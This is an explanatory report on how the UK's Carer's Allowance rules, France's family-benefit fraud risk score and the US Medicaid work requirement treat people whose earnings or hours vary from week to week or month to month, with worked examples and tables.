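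Some of the debts also overstated what carers owed, because Universal Credit falls by £1 for every £1 of Carer's Allowance. About 70 percent of people on Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit. If DWP decides that the shop worker wasn't entitled to £2,165.80 of Carer's Allowance, and she was on Universal Credit all year, it has probably underpaid her Universal Credit by a similar amount. The two computer systems don't share this information, so she has to ask for the arrears herself. Sayce heard of carers who had repaid their debts in full without receiving their arrears.

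### The alerts that nobody opened

DWP could have caught most of these overpayments within weeks using data it already held. In autumn 2018 it connected Carer's Allowance to the HMRC payroll feed through the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service. The service produced an alert when a carer got a first wage or when reported pay went over the limit. It discarded clearly irrelevant alerts, such as those for people with no live claim, and queued the rest for staff.

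DWP's analysts designed an algorithm to rank the alerts in the queue, putting first those that should save or recover the most money, which Sayce calls the most "fruitful". It used only the type of alert and how often the employer paid the carer, so it was closer to a fixed rule than to a learned model. It did not use how far the pay was over the limit or how much it fluctuated. DWP says the size of the excess doesn't matter because any excess removes the whole payment. That is true of a single week, but a carer who has been over the limit every other week for three years owes far more than one who went over it once, and the ranking didn't take that into account.

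From 2020/21 to 2023/24, staff processed only about half of the alerts. DWP had justified the system to the Treasury as a way to save money, and could meet its savings target by processing half. The business case didn't include the value of an early warning to carers.

The system deleted an alert after 187 days if nobody had opened it and no new alert had arrived for the same carer. Each new alert was added to the old one and restarted the 187 days. Someone who went over the limit once would probably drop out of the queue, while someone with uneven pay, like the shop worker who goes over it every fortnight, could stay there indefinitely without anyone opening their alerts. Sayce heard of an alert that had waited for more than five years. When a caseworker did open one, they checked the carer's earnings back to 2019, so the whole debt arrived at once. In 2023/24, DWP identified 339 new overpayments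 of more than £10,000, though not all of them came from alerts or earnings.

Some evidence suggests that DWP would have done about as well opening alerts at random as following the algorithm's ranking. In 2024/25, staff processed 76 percent of alerts and detected or prevented an overpayment in 29 percent of the cases they investigated. The year before, when they processed about half, the figure was 30 percent. If the algorithm had put the alerts most likely to reveal an overpayment first, going further down the queue should have lowered that rate. The comparison is imperfect because the mix of alerts may have changed between the two years, and the later figure comes from unpublished management data.

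Sayce rejected press comparisons with Horizon, the faulty accounting software behind the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions of its branch managers, because she found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong. Accurate data may even have made things worse for some carers. They knew that HMRC shared their wage data with DWP, so when they heard nothing, they concluded that they were following the rules.

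### Reassessing ten years of cases

The government published Sayce's report in November 2025 and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations in full or in part. It admitted that its guidance on averaging had misstated the law since 2015, five years before the guidance that Sayce had singled out. DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) gives the period as 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025. DWP began reassessing cases on 13 April 2026.

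DWP expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). It has £75 million for this over three financial years, though the minister Stephen Timms told MPs he hoped to finish in two, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance Overpayments Debate* (2026). DWP already has the records it needs for most cases, but it has deleted some older ones under data protection rules. It planned to open an online form for the carers affected in late 2026. In UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), an October answer about carers who were still waiting, Timms did not say how many cases had been completed. *Update on Carer's Allowance*, from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes a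 new study of whether DWP is bringing the problem under control.

DWP expects averaging to change the result in about one in eight of the cases it is reviewing, assuming each of the 25,000 carers has one case. This suggests that most of the debts would have existed under correct guidance too. Sayce and the government disagree most about whether carers should have to pay those debts, which the estimate doesn't settle.

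Sayce wanted DWP to classify every debt it had calculated under the flawed guidance as official error and stop collecting it. She argued that carers couldn't know which changes to report when nobody had told them how DWP measured their earnings. The government only partially accepted this. It pointed out that some carers had wrongly assumed DWP would always average their earnings, and so hadn't reported the weeks when they earned too much. It therefore chose to recalculate each debt. A carer whose pay averaged £200 still owes money, even if she had the same misleading information as one whose pay averaged £190. Sayce's position seems stronger for debts that came from an instruction carers couldn't have followed, and the government's for people who took a full-time job and didn't report it.

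DWP gave different reasons for the other recommendations it accepted only in part. Sayce proposed giving carers a say in the averaging period, including a choice between a month and a year. DWP replied that the benefit is weekly, that calculations over other periods are complex, and that its staff have to consider all the evidence before deciding. It offered clearer decision letters, and carers who disagree can challenge the decision afterwards. It wanted to do user research before committing to an online earnings calculator. It excluded debts attributed to unclear rules on work expenses, because it didn't agree that the rules had been unclear. On unpaid Universal Credit arrears, it said its systems couldn't offset one benefit against the other automatically until 2027/28 at the earliest, and it was looking into a manual process in the meantime.

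DWP rejected two recommendations outright. One was for a full operational audit, which DWP considered unnecessary after so many previous inquiries. The other concerned DWP's definition of fraud. The official statistics can count an overpayment as fraud if the claimant could reasonably have been expected to know the effect on their benefit. Sayce thought this unfair to carers who had faced unclear rules. DWP defended the definition as meeting national statistical standards and promised to explain it better.

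DWP also kept collecting the debts it was about to reassess. In Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), Timms argued that the department had to balance fairness to carers with its duty to taxpayers. The Work and Pensions Committee, a group of MPs who oversee the department, asked for the costs and benefits of sending demands that DWP might later have to cancel, and called the decision "the latest in a torrent of missteps". DWP can waive a debt that is harming someone's health or welfare, but it rarely does. In 2025/26 it received 18 requests from carers and granted three, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026).

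### Replacing the cliff edge

In October 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the cliff edge (HM Treasury, *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons*, 2026). From 2030-31, carers in England and Wales will lose £1 of the allowance for each £1 they earn over the limit (Lanyon, *End to carer's allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). Until then the cliff edge remains, and in 2026-27 it is set at £204 a week.

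A taper and an average fix different problems. For example, a second carer who earns £150 and £250 in alternate weeks averages £200 a week, which is £4 over the 2025/26 limit. The table shows what each carer would owe if DWP had paid her the full allowance every week for a year.

| Rule | £150 and £230 (average £190) | £150 and £250 (average £200) |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge, each week alone | £2,165.80 | £2,165.80 |
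| Cliff edge, two-week average | £0 | £4,331.60 |
| Taper, each week alone | £884 | £1,404 |
| Taper, two-week average | £0 | £208 |

Averaging alone clears the first carer's debt but doubles the second's, because her average is just over the limit and she loses the allowance for every week of the year. The taper alone, applied to the weekly test, greatly reduces both debts, but the first carer still pays £884 more than a colleague with the same yearly earnings and steady pay. Only averaging and the taper together bring the debts close to what each carer's average pay would justify. The government has announced the taper, but under the current regulations decision makers still have discretion over whether to average earnings.

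### Why short and long windows can harm the same people

The weekly test for Carer's Allowance uses a person's actual earnings for each week, while Robodebt used a yearly average. But both can produce a debt for someone with uneven pay when someone who earned the same total in steady amounts would owe nothing.

With a short window, the unused part of a limit or allowance expires quickly. The shop worker earns £46 less than the limit in her low weeks and £34 more in her high weeks. Her total over a fortnight is within the limit, but the weekly test ignores the £46 and counts the £34 against her. Similarly, the mother on Universal Credit loses her £400 work allowance in the month without a wage. The more a person's pay varies, the more of these allowances she loses, while a person with steady pay loses none.

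There is still a good case for short windows. Suppose a man has earned £1,200 a month for at least a year and then loses his job. Under a monthly window, his earnings count as zero in the first full month without pay. Under an average of the previous twelve months, they would count as £1,100 in that month, £600 after six months and zero only after a year. If his benefit fell by 55 pence for each pound of counted earnings, and he had no work allowance, the average would leave him with £605 less in the first month. For someone without savings, that could be worse than occasionally losing a work allowance.

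Short windows can also reveal overpayments sooner. DWP worried that if it averaged earnings over a year, it might pay a carer for all twelve months and only then find that she had been over the limit. Sayce called this a very reasonable concern, and such a debt could be as large as the £4,331.60 in the table. Britain's older tax credits, which depended on yearly income, left many families with overpayments to repay for much the same reason. But a weekly window only prevents large debts if someone checks earnings as the weeks pass, and DWP left half of its alerts unopened.

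Another argument applies only to Carer's Allowance, whose earnings limit is meant to check that a carer still has time for 35 hours of care each week. If the shop worker's father misses care in a week when she works more, her working less in another week doesn't make up for it. Sayce thought the limit a poor test of this because it measures earnings, not hours. At the wage the limit implies, £230 is less than 19 hours' work, so even in her busier weeks, her job and 35 hours of care take less than 54 hours in total.

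Sayce proposes letting carers choose their averaging period, which would keep the weekly or monthly test for anyone who needs a quick response. A carer with a seasonal job could choose a year and accept the risk of a bill at the end. DWP would have to tell her during the year how close she was to the limit, and could do so using the payroll reports it already receives.

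## France's family-benefit risk score: changing circumstances counted as risk

In Australia and Britain, fixed rules gave people with uneven pay the wrong amount of benefit. France's national family-benefit fund, Cnaf, uses a learned model to choose whose file to check, not to set payments. Each month the model gives every household a risk score, and several of the facts that raise it are signs that the household's circumstances have changed.

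Cnaf and its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. The two most relevant here are the RSA, a minimum income for people with little or no money coming in, and the prime d'activité, which tops up low wages. People on either benefit declare their income every three months, so someone whose pay keeps changing must report new figures correctly four times a year.

### From random audits to a ranked list

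The fund published its current model in January 2026, the month it came into use. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the statisticians built it. Every year, staff audit about 6,000 households picked at random. The statisticians took two years of these audits, 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023, and marked each household that had received at least €600 too much over at least six months. That was 18 percent of them. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

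log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of such an overpayment, each x is a fact about the household, and each b is a weight the statisticians estimated from the audits.

Training the model on random audits is a strength. If the fund had instead used files picked out by its previous model, the data would have covered mainly the kinds of household the fund already suspected, with very little about errors elsewhere. The fund also leaves the formula unchanged for several years, so the results of new checks don't feed back into it.

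The statisticians left out sex, nationality, address, the results of past checks, and records of how often people contact the fund. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the lawyer for the groups suing the fund, writes in *Mémoire en réplique* that one earlier version counted the days a person had logged in to the website, and that the 2014 version multiplied the odds by 1.85 for some people who had recently been widowed, divorced or separated.

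The current model has two versions because the fund changed its income declarations in March 2025 and now fills in most of the figures itself. A check can go back two years, so one version with 17 variables scores the months before the change, and another with 11 variables scores the months after it. The final score weights the two by the number of months each covers. By the end of November 2026, 21 of the previous 24 months came after the change in most of France, so the second version made up seven-eighths of the score. From March 2027, only the second version will be used.

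Staff get a list of files with the highest scores at the top. They can skip files, and they also consider travel when choosing home visits. In 2024, when the fund was still using a model from 2018, the score led to 166,000 checks. That is about 0.5 percent of the fund's 31.5 million checks, but most of the others were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. The score accounted for 46 percent of the 91,000 on-site checks, which are the most intrusive kind. Staff classified 7 percent of the score-driven cases as fraud.

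How closely staff follow the list is disputed. According to minutes of a working group of the fund's ethics committee, Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), staff check almost all of the top 1 percent of files. The same minutes report that under the 2018 model, 37 percent of files with a score of 0.9 or higher went unchecked for the next twelve months. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless far more than 1 percent of files score above 0.9. A higher score did make a check more likely. According to figures the fund gave the court, staff checked 28 percent of files scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 and 63 percent of those scoring above 0.9 within a year.

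### The changes that raise a score

The table gives the published odds ratios for the variables that most directly measure change or stability. An odds ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of an outcome, other things being equal. The last column gives the share of audited files with each characteristic that contained a large, long-lasting overpayment.

| Fact on file | Odds ratio, months before pre-filling | Odds ratio, months after | Files with the overpayment |
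|---|---|---|---|
| No move on or off the RSA in 24 months | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| One move | 1.1 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Two or more moves | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Change in self-employed activity in 24 months | 1.8 | Not used | 46% |
| Any self-employed activity in 24 months | Not used | 1.8 | 44% |
| Past income reduced or disregarded in the last 12 months | 1.2 | Not used | 26% |
| A child who is a student | 1.5 | Not used | 24% |
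| Recipient or partner retired | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8% |

According to the fund, repeated moves on and off the RSA suggest frequent changes in income or family, which give people more chances to forget or misreport something. It says that changes in self-employment point to an "unstable work situation", and that students often move, change status and take seasonal jobs. Retired people score lower, it explains, because their situation is "relatively stable", with a constant income, no dependent children and settled housing.

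This is the clearest case in the report of change counted as a warning sign. The audits did find more overpayments in files with such changes, so the statisticians didn't write a prejudice into the formula. But 63 percent of the households with two or more RSA moves, and 54 percent of those with changes in self-employment, had no overpayment of the kind the model predicts.

The model also doesn't distinguish people who report changes well from people who report them badly. If each switch counts separately, a waiter who leaves the RSA for a summer job and goes back on it in October has two moves, even if he declared all his income on time, while someone who started work without reporting it may have none on file. Passing a check won't lower the waiter's score, because the fund excluded past checks from the formula. It only protects him from another score-driven check for a minimum period,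 which the fund planned to extend from 12 or 18 months to 24 in March 2026.

Some of the estimates are based on few households. Those with a change in self-employment made up about 1 percent of the sample, or roughly 120 files, so the estimate of 1.8 for that group is much less precise than the decimal place implies. The published table gives no margins of error.

### What an odds ratio does to a probability

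An odds ratio of 1.8 multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 1.8, not the probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At a probability of 18 percent, the odds are 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.395, which convert back to a probability of 0.395 ÷ 1.395, or about 28 percent.

When a household has several characteristics, the formula multiplies their odds ratios. The next table uses ratios from the second version of the model. The last row adds a variable, with an odds ratio of 2.9, for people who repeatedly correct the income figures the fund has filled in for them.

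| Household | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 18% |
| Two or more RSA moves | 1.8 | 28% |
| The same, and self-employed | 3.24 | 42% |
| The same, and repeated corrections | 9.40 | 67% |

The 18 percent is only an illustration, because it is the average for the whole sample, which already includes people with these characteristics. A real household's starting point also depends on its other variables.

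Households with two or more RSA moves had an overpayment rate of 37 percent, against 16 percent for those with none, an odds ratio of about 3.1. In the first version of the model, however, the moves themselves have an odds ratio of only 1.3. Much of the rest comes from factors that often accompany them, such as being on the RSA or receiving a large prime d'activité, which has an odds ratio of up to 2.7. Deleting the variable for RSA moves would therefore leave most of these households with fairly high scores, because the benefits they receive would still count towards the score.

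Students who had told the fund they were keeping their term-time housing over the summer had an overpayment rate of 17 percent, slightly lower than everyone else's 18 percent. The first version of the score still multiplies their odds by 1.8, because their other characteristics would have predicted an even lower rate.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make the fund stop using the score. They argue that it discriminates directly and indirectly. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a legally protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is a necessary and appropriate way to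 achieve it.

French law doesn't treat having an irregular life as a protected characteristic, but it does protect particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. The argument about changing circumstances therefore has to rest on poverty. In *Mémoire en observations*, a January 2026 brief on the new model, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh attacks the variables for RSA moves and self-employment on this ground, citing the fund's own phrase about the "instability of situations". The fund answers that it needs such facts to calculate benefits anyway. He replies that using a fact to work out what someone is due is different from using it to decide whom to investigate, which seems right. A waiter benefits when the fund knows that his job has ended, but not when it uses that fact to move him up the list of people to investigate.

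The evidence of unequal effects comes mostly from the fund's own statistics. Households on the RSA made up 13 percent of recipient households in 2024 but 51 percent of those checked because of their score. Single parents made up 16 percent of households but 49 percent of those checks. Part of the gap for single parents reflects real differences in error, since 31 percent of their files had a large, long-running overpayment, compared with 18 percent overall. But at those rates, single parents account for only 27 percent of such overpayments, well below their 49 percent share of the checks.

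The difference comes from ranking. When staff can check only roughly the top 1 percent of files, a group with moderately higher risk can make up a large share of them, even if the score is accurate. The fund expects the imbalance to shrink as staff check more files. It estimates that single parents would make up about half of the top 1 percent and 40 to 43 percent of the top 5 percent. The lower figure would still be far more than their share of the overpayments, and checking the top 5 percent would require about five times as many checks.

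The Défenseur des droits, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, sent the court its opinion in October 2025. In the passages that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes, it found that the fund had not shown that checking some protected groups more heavily was necessary and appropriate, or that there was no indirect discrimination. This is narrower than the confirmation of serious discrimination that La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes. It is still a serious finding, because the Défenseur thought the organizations challenging the fund had produced enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to it. The opinion concerned the 2018 model, whose variables the fund had refused to release.

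European data protection law also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could count as such a decision, and the organisations argue the same about Cnaf's score. The fund replies that its staff choose which files to open, and that a check only requires a person to answer questions. The Défenseur rejected the second point, describing checks as a source of worry and an intrusion into private life. A study that the fund commissioned from the researcher Vincent Dubois also found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a file had been selected.

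The organisations suggest replacing the score with random checks, or with checks that start from fraud patterns identified by people. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed making checks random whenever there was no sign of fraud. The fund objects that random selection would put more pressure on households with no income, and its figures support this. Such households made up 28 percent of the audit sample, but only 15 percent of them had the overpayment, since someone who earns nothing has no earnings to misreport. The rate was 26 percent among households earning less than 0.4 times the minimum wage. The fund says small incomes can vary a lot from month to month.

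This shows that random checks would also burden people, but the score shifts that burden from people with no income to people with a small, uneven one. Whether the shift is justified depends on how many more overpayments the score finds. If the 18 percent rate still holds, 166,000 random checks would find about 30,000 large, long overpayments. The fund hasn't published the equivalent figure for the new model. The ethics committee's October minutes, Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), report that the new model did better than the 2018 model in tests but give no numbers. The fund plans to compare the new model with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money. Those results would do more to settle whether the score is necessary than anything in the briefs.

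The fund also plans to track how often its staff check various groups, including students and the self-employed. People who move on and off the RSA aren't one of those groups, although the model has a variable for such moves.

Ten more organisations have since joined the case (no. 498440). La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there was no sign of a published ruling by early December.

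### Looking only for overpayments

Someone with uneven pay can also receive too little. For example, a shop assistant who mistakenly declares her gross pay will appear to earn more than she does. Underpayments made up a quarter (about €420 million) of the €1.68 billion in errors that the fund's checks found in 2024. But the statisticians trained the model to predict only overpayments.

When members of the ethics committee questioned this, the fund replied that it estimated 90 percent of underpayments are corrected within two years without a targeted check, compared with 40 percent of overpayments. Staff also examine the whole file, so a check prompted by a suspected overpayment can end with the household getting money.

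This is a reasonable case for giving more weight to overpayments, but a weaker one for ignoring underpayments. Two years is a long time for someone on a minimum income to wait for missing money. A household that is probably owed €2,000 and probably owes nothing goes to the bottom of the list, so it doesn't benefit from the thorough checks. The fund does use its data in separate campaigns to find people who could claim benefits, notably the prime d'activité. It could also have trained a second model on large underpayments, since the random audits record those too.

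The €600 threshold is the same as in 2018, but benefits have risen with inflation, so errors that are smaller in real terms now count. When asked in the working group what would happen with a €1,000 threshold, the fund said that finding out would mean building a new model, which it considered disproportionate work.

### Filling in the form instead

Many of the model's variables suggest that the errors come as much from the declaration as from the person filling it in. Child maintenance is one of the clearest examples. In the first version, people who had to answer the quarterly question about maintenance had an odds ratio of 1.9. About 26 percent of them had a large, long overpayment, compared with 7 percent of people who never had to answer it. The odds were the same whether or not they received maintenance, so the variable seems mainly to identify people who have to make quarterly declarations.

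Help with paperwork is associated with far fewer errors. Only 6 percent of households whose file a legal guardian manages had the overpayment, and their odds ratio was 0.3. The fund attributes the lower rate to the help they get with their declarations, but these households differ in other ways too, so the guardian can't explain the whole gap.

The March 2025 reform applies the same idea to almost everyone. First, employers began printing on each payslip the exact amount to declare for the RSA and the prime d'activité. Then the fund began filling in the declaration with figures from employers' payroll reports and from agencies that pay unemployment or sickness benefits. Someone with three short jobs in a quarter no longer has to work out which of several figures on each payslip counts. This removes a source of error that most affects people whose pay changes, without identifying or investigating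 them.

Payroll data doesn't cover self-employed people, who still have to declare their own earnings, and the second version of the model still gives them an odds ratio of 1.8. The fund also can't tell from payroll data whether two people have started living together.

The odds ratio for two or more RSA moves rose from 1.3 in the first version to 1.8 in the second, but these households don't necessarily make more errors than before. The second version dropped eight variables, including the amount of RSA received, and the remaining variables may have absorbed some of their effect. An odds ratio is also relative to a household's starting risk. In an invented example, if pre-filling cut that risk from 18 to 10 percent, a ratio of 1.8 would raise it to about 17 percent, whereas the old ratio of 1.3 would have raised the old risk to about 22 percent.

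The new variable for corrections is more worrying. If someone lowers the pre-filled income by an average of more than €150 a month in at least two quarterly declarations, and the unit that handles such corrections hasn't examined them, the model multiplies that person's odds by 2.9. This is the largest factor for any single variable, shared only with the top band of total benefits. The fund told its ethics committee that corrections are rare and usually mistaken, but acknowledged that payroll data are sometimes wrong, mostly because information arrives late. People who often change employers probably encounter these errors more often.

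The statisticians couldn't have observed anyone making such a correction, because their audits ended in March 2023 and pre-filling began in October 2024. They estimated the effect from payroll data, apparently by finding people who had declared less than their employers reported. Those people were filling in a blank form, and many may have picked the wrong figure. Someone who sees the official figure and changes it twice may also be confused, or may have a payslip that proves the figure wrong. The model assigns both the same risk until someone checks the correction, so the quickest remedy would be for the fund to check corrections before counting them.

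## Work schedules set by software and the US Medicaid hours test

The benefit systems described so far misjudged pay that was already uneven. For many US shop and restaurant workers, the software their employers use to schedule shifts also helps make their pay uneven. A federal law now makes Medicaid coverage for millions of low-income adults depend on 80 hours of work or similar activity a month, so workers whose hours change could also lose their health insurance.

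### From sales forecast to shift

Many employers in retail and food service use just-in-time scheduling, which matches staff numbers closely to customer demand to keep labour costs down. In outline, scheduling software works like this:

1. A statistical model, often a learned one, forecasts sales or customers for each hour of the coming weeks from past sales, the day of the week, the season and similar facts.
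2. A fixed ratio, such as one worker for every 20 customers an hour, turns the forecast into a number of staff.
3. An algorithm fills those places as cheaply as it can, using the hours when workers have said they are available.
4. A manager publishes the schedule, then adds, moves or cancels shifts as the forecast changes or the day's sales come in.

Suppose a café expects 120 customers an hour on Saturday and schedules six people. If Friday's forecast drops to 80, the café needs only four people, and the manager cancels two shifts. Demand is easier to predict a day ahead than a month ahead, so an employer that pays nothing for late changes saves money by setting shifts late.

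When demand changes, part-time workers absorb most of the change in hours. Suppose a shop needs 400 hours of work a week. It guarantees 280 to full-time staff and divides the other 120 among six part-timers. If expected demand falls by 10 percent, the shop needs 40 fewer hours and cuts them all from the part-timers, who lose a third of their hours, going from 20 each to about 13.

It is unclear how much software is to blame for unpredictable schedules. *Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 New York Times report that some employees with computer-generated schedules rarely learned their hours more than three days before the week began. But managers also schedule unpredictably without software, and earlier research has found large differences between managers at the same company. An employer could also set the software to give everyone two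 weeks' notice and a minimum number of hours, if it were willing to pay for hours it might not need.

### The link between schedules and hardship

*Hard Times* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019) surveyed retail and food workers to see whether those with unpredictable schedules suffer more hardship. It recruited them in 2017 and 2018 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at people who listed one of 115 large retail or food companies as their employer. About 58,600 people started the questionnaire, and 28,548 hourly workers finished it.

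Only 35 percent of the workers had at least two weeks' notice of their schedules, and 17 percent had two days or less. In the previous month, 71 percent had a shift's timing changed, 25 percent worked on call and 15 percent had a shift cancelled. On average, a worker's shortest week that month was 36 percent shorter than the longest, for example 16 hours compared with 25.

The researchers counted how many of four problems each worker had: less than two weeks' notice, on-call shifts, cancelled shifts and timing changes. They compared workers' hardship over the previous year, adjusting for wages, household income, education, family and other features of the job. The table shows the difference in percentage points from workers with none of these problems. Housing hardship means moving in with others for lack of money, or sleeping in a shelter, a car or somewhere similar.

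| Schedule problems | Share of workers | Hunger | Housing hardship | Any of seven hardships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | +4 | +2 | +5 |
| 2 | 29% | +10 | +4 | +11 |
| 3 | 13% | +16 | +8 | +16 |
| 4 | 3% | +26 | +16 | +21 |

Of the four problems, cancelled shifts had the strongest link with hunger, at 13 points. This makes sense because a cancelled shift takes away pay, while a moved one may not.

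A survey like this can't prove that schedules cause hardship. People in trouble may take worse jobs, and the hardship questions covered twelve months while the schedule questions covered one. Schneider and Harknett's results barely changed when they compared workers within the same company or looked only at people with at least a year in the job. They also surveyed 1,000 workers three times so they could measure schedules before hardship. The link with hunger held up well, but the link with housing hardship remained clear only for people with all four problems, who at 3 percent of the sample would number only about 30.

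The case for some causal effect on hunger is fairly strong. Adjusting for household income may understate the effect, because lost shifts lower income. The sample is a weaker point, since people annoyed about their schedules may have been more likely to click on the advertisement.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, used a national government survey from 2021 and 2022 to measure how much workers' monthly hours vary. The average coefficient of variation was 0.37, and in the lowest-paid fifth of workers it was 0.70. These figures include months without work, and the lowest-paid fifth averaged 5.5 months without earnings out of 24. Some workers were in that fifth because they had been out of work for part of 2021, so the gap between low and high earners looks larger than it would in a comparison by hourly wage.

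Almost 40 percent of low-income households reported irregular work schedules, and in two-thirds of those cases the irregular schedule was the employer's choice rather than the worker's.

### What advance notice is worth

Nokhiz and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the effect of notice. Each simulated worker receives pay every week for 26 weeks and chooses how much to spend and how much to save. The worker tries to maximise this total:

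√c₁ + 0.95√c₂ + 0.95²√c₃ + …

Here c₁ is spending in the first week, c₂ in the second, and so on. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar in a week adds less than the one before, so steady spending beats a good week followed by a bad one. The factor of 0.95 makes later weeks count for less. Workers can't borrow, but they can carry savings over to the next week, when the savings grow or shrink by a random percentage.

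Random shocks raise or lower pay by up to 40 percent. Within an income group, people have the same pay, shocks and savings, and differ only in how many weeks ahead they know their pay, from none to all 26.

A simplified example shows why notice helps. A worker with no savings earns $500 this week and will earn either $500 or $100 next week, with equal chances. If she knows that it will be $100, she spends $300 in each week. If she doesn't know, she saves about $136 under the formula (without the 0.95), so she spends $364 this week and, if next week's pay is $100, $236 the next. If next week's pay is $500, she has gone without the $136 this week unnecessarily. Notice doesn't change her income, but it lets her spread it better across the two weeks.

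In the full simulation, workers in every income group did better with more notice, and about 13 weeks' notice was nearly as good as 26. Lower-paid workers needed more notice than higher-paid ones to get close to the maximum. Two weeks' notice helped more than paying workers twice what they had lost in a bad week.

The direction of these results is believable, but their size is weak evidence about the effect of work schedules. Every worker starts with $123,840, the median wealth of US households. That wealth can gain or lose about 10 percent, or more than $12,000, in a single week, while a 40 percent cut costs someone in the lowest income group at most about $450. Workers with notice know their future investment returns as well as their future pay, so much of the benefit probably comes from knowing the returns. The researchers mention giving notice of pay alone but didn't test it. They do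 prove mathematically that notice of pay can help when savings keep a constant value, and that in some cases the benefit grows in proportion to the number of weeks' notice.

### The 80-hour rule

The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 added a work requirement to the Medicaid health insurance programme. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the details in its rule *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). The requirement covers the roughly 20 million adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Medicaid expansion that most states have adopted. Many are exempt, including parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women and people whose health seriously limits their ability to work.

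Everyone else has several ways to pass in a given month, according to the agency's slides, CMS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026):

- They can do at least 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme, or a mix of these and part-time study.
- They can study at least half-time.
- They can have a household income of at least $580 that month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.
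- If they are seasonal workers, they can have an average monthly income of at least $580 over the previous six months.

The law uses the tax code's definition of a seasonal worker, which is meant for people such as farm labourers and shop staff hired only for the holidays. Someone who works in a shop all year with changing hours probably doesn't qualify.

Each state chooses how many months a person must pass the hours test. For new applicants, the state checks the one, two or three months immediately before the application, and they must pass in all of them. People already on Medicaid must pass in at least one month between renewals, which for most of them will come every six months. A state can require more months but can't choose which ones, and it can check more often than every six months.

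States must try data matching first, and they can't ask for more proof if the available records show that someone has passed or is exempt. For students, CMS points to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges. For illness, states can use medical claims from the previous twelve months. If the records don't show that someone has passed or is exempt, the person has 30 days to respond to a notice before the state can refuse or end their cover. Until 2028, states may accept a signed statement in place of documents. After that, they must ask for documents wherever these are reasonably available.

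### A worker who averages 80 hours

Suppose a shop assistant works 100 hours and 60 hours in alternate months. She averages 80, with a coefficient of variation of 0.25, so her hours vary less than the average in the Brookings data. She would still fail a simple 80-hour monthly test every other month. In those months, she might qualify through the income test instead, depending on her wage.

| | 100-hour month | 60-hour month |
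|---|---|---|
| 80-hour test | Pass | Fail |
| Income at $9 an hour | $900, pass | $540, fail |
| Income at $11 an hour | $1,100, pass | $660, pass |

She needs about $9.67 an hour to reach $580 in 60 hours. The median wage in Schneider and Harknett's survey was $11, so many workers like her would pass every month. At $9 an hour, she falls $40 short every second month, although her income averages $720 a month. She would pass under the six-month average, but only if the state counted her as a seasonal worker.

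She can also make up the missing hours with community service. If the state has no record of her hours, it may estimate them by dividing her income by $7.25. Her $540 then counts as about 74.5 hours, and she needs only 5.5 more. If her payslip shows 60 hours, she needs 20 more, so having better records can leave her worse off.

At $9 an hour and with no other activities, the outcome depends on her state's choices:

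| When the state checks | Months she must pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At application | The previous month | Passes only after a 100-hour month |
| At application | The previous two or three months | Always fails |
| At six-monthly renewal | Any one, two or three | Always passes |
| At six-monthly renewal | Four or more | Always fails |
| Every month | That month | Fails half the time |

People with uneven hours can meet the federal rule much more easily than they could meet an 80-hour test every month, if their state requires few months of compliance and checks only at renewal. Applicants have less protection because failing to meet the requirement in a single month can keep them from enrolling.

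Even a high hourly wage doesn't help someone in a month when they get no work. A state may excuse people who are in hospital or travelling for serious medical treatment, or who live in a disaster area or a county with high unemployment. None of these exceptions applies just because an employer has cut someone's shifts.

### Where the requirement stands in December 2026

The rule took effect on 31 July 2026. The legal deadline for states is still 1 January 2027, but in November the government offered them a six-month grace period. Before July 2027, states that take it can't refuse or end anyone's cover for failing the requirement (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). They still have to check who is complying during that time.

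States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. About a dozen had said by late November that they would, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa said it would go ahead on 1 December as planned, and some other states had already started. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement.

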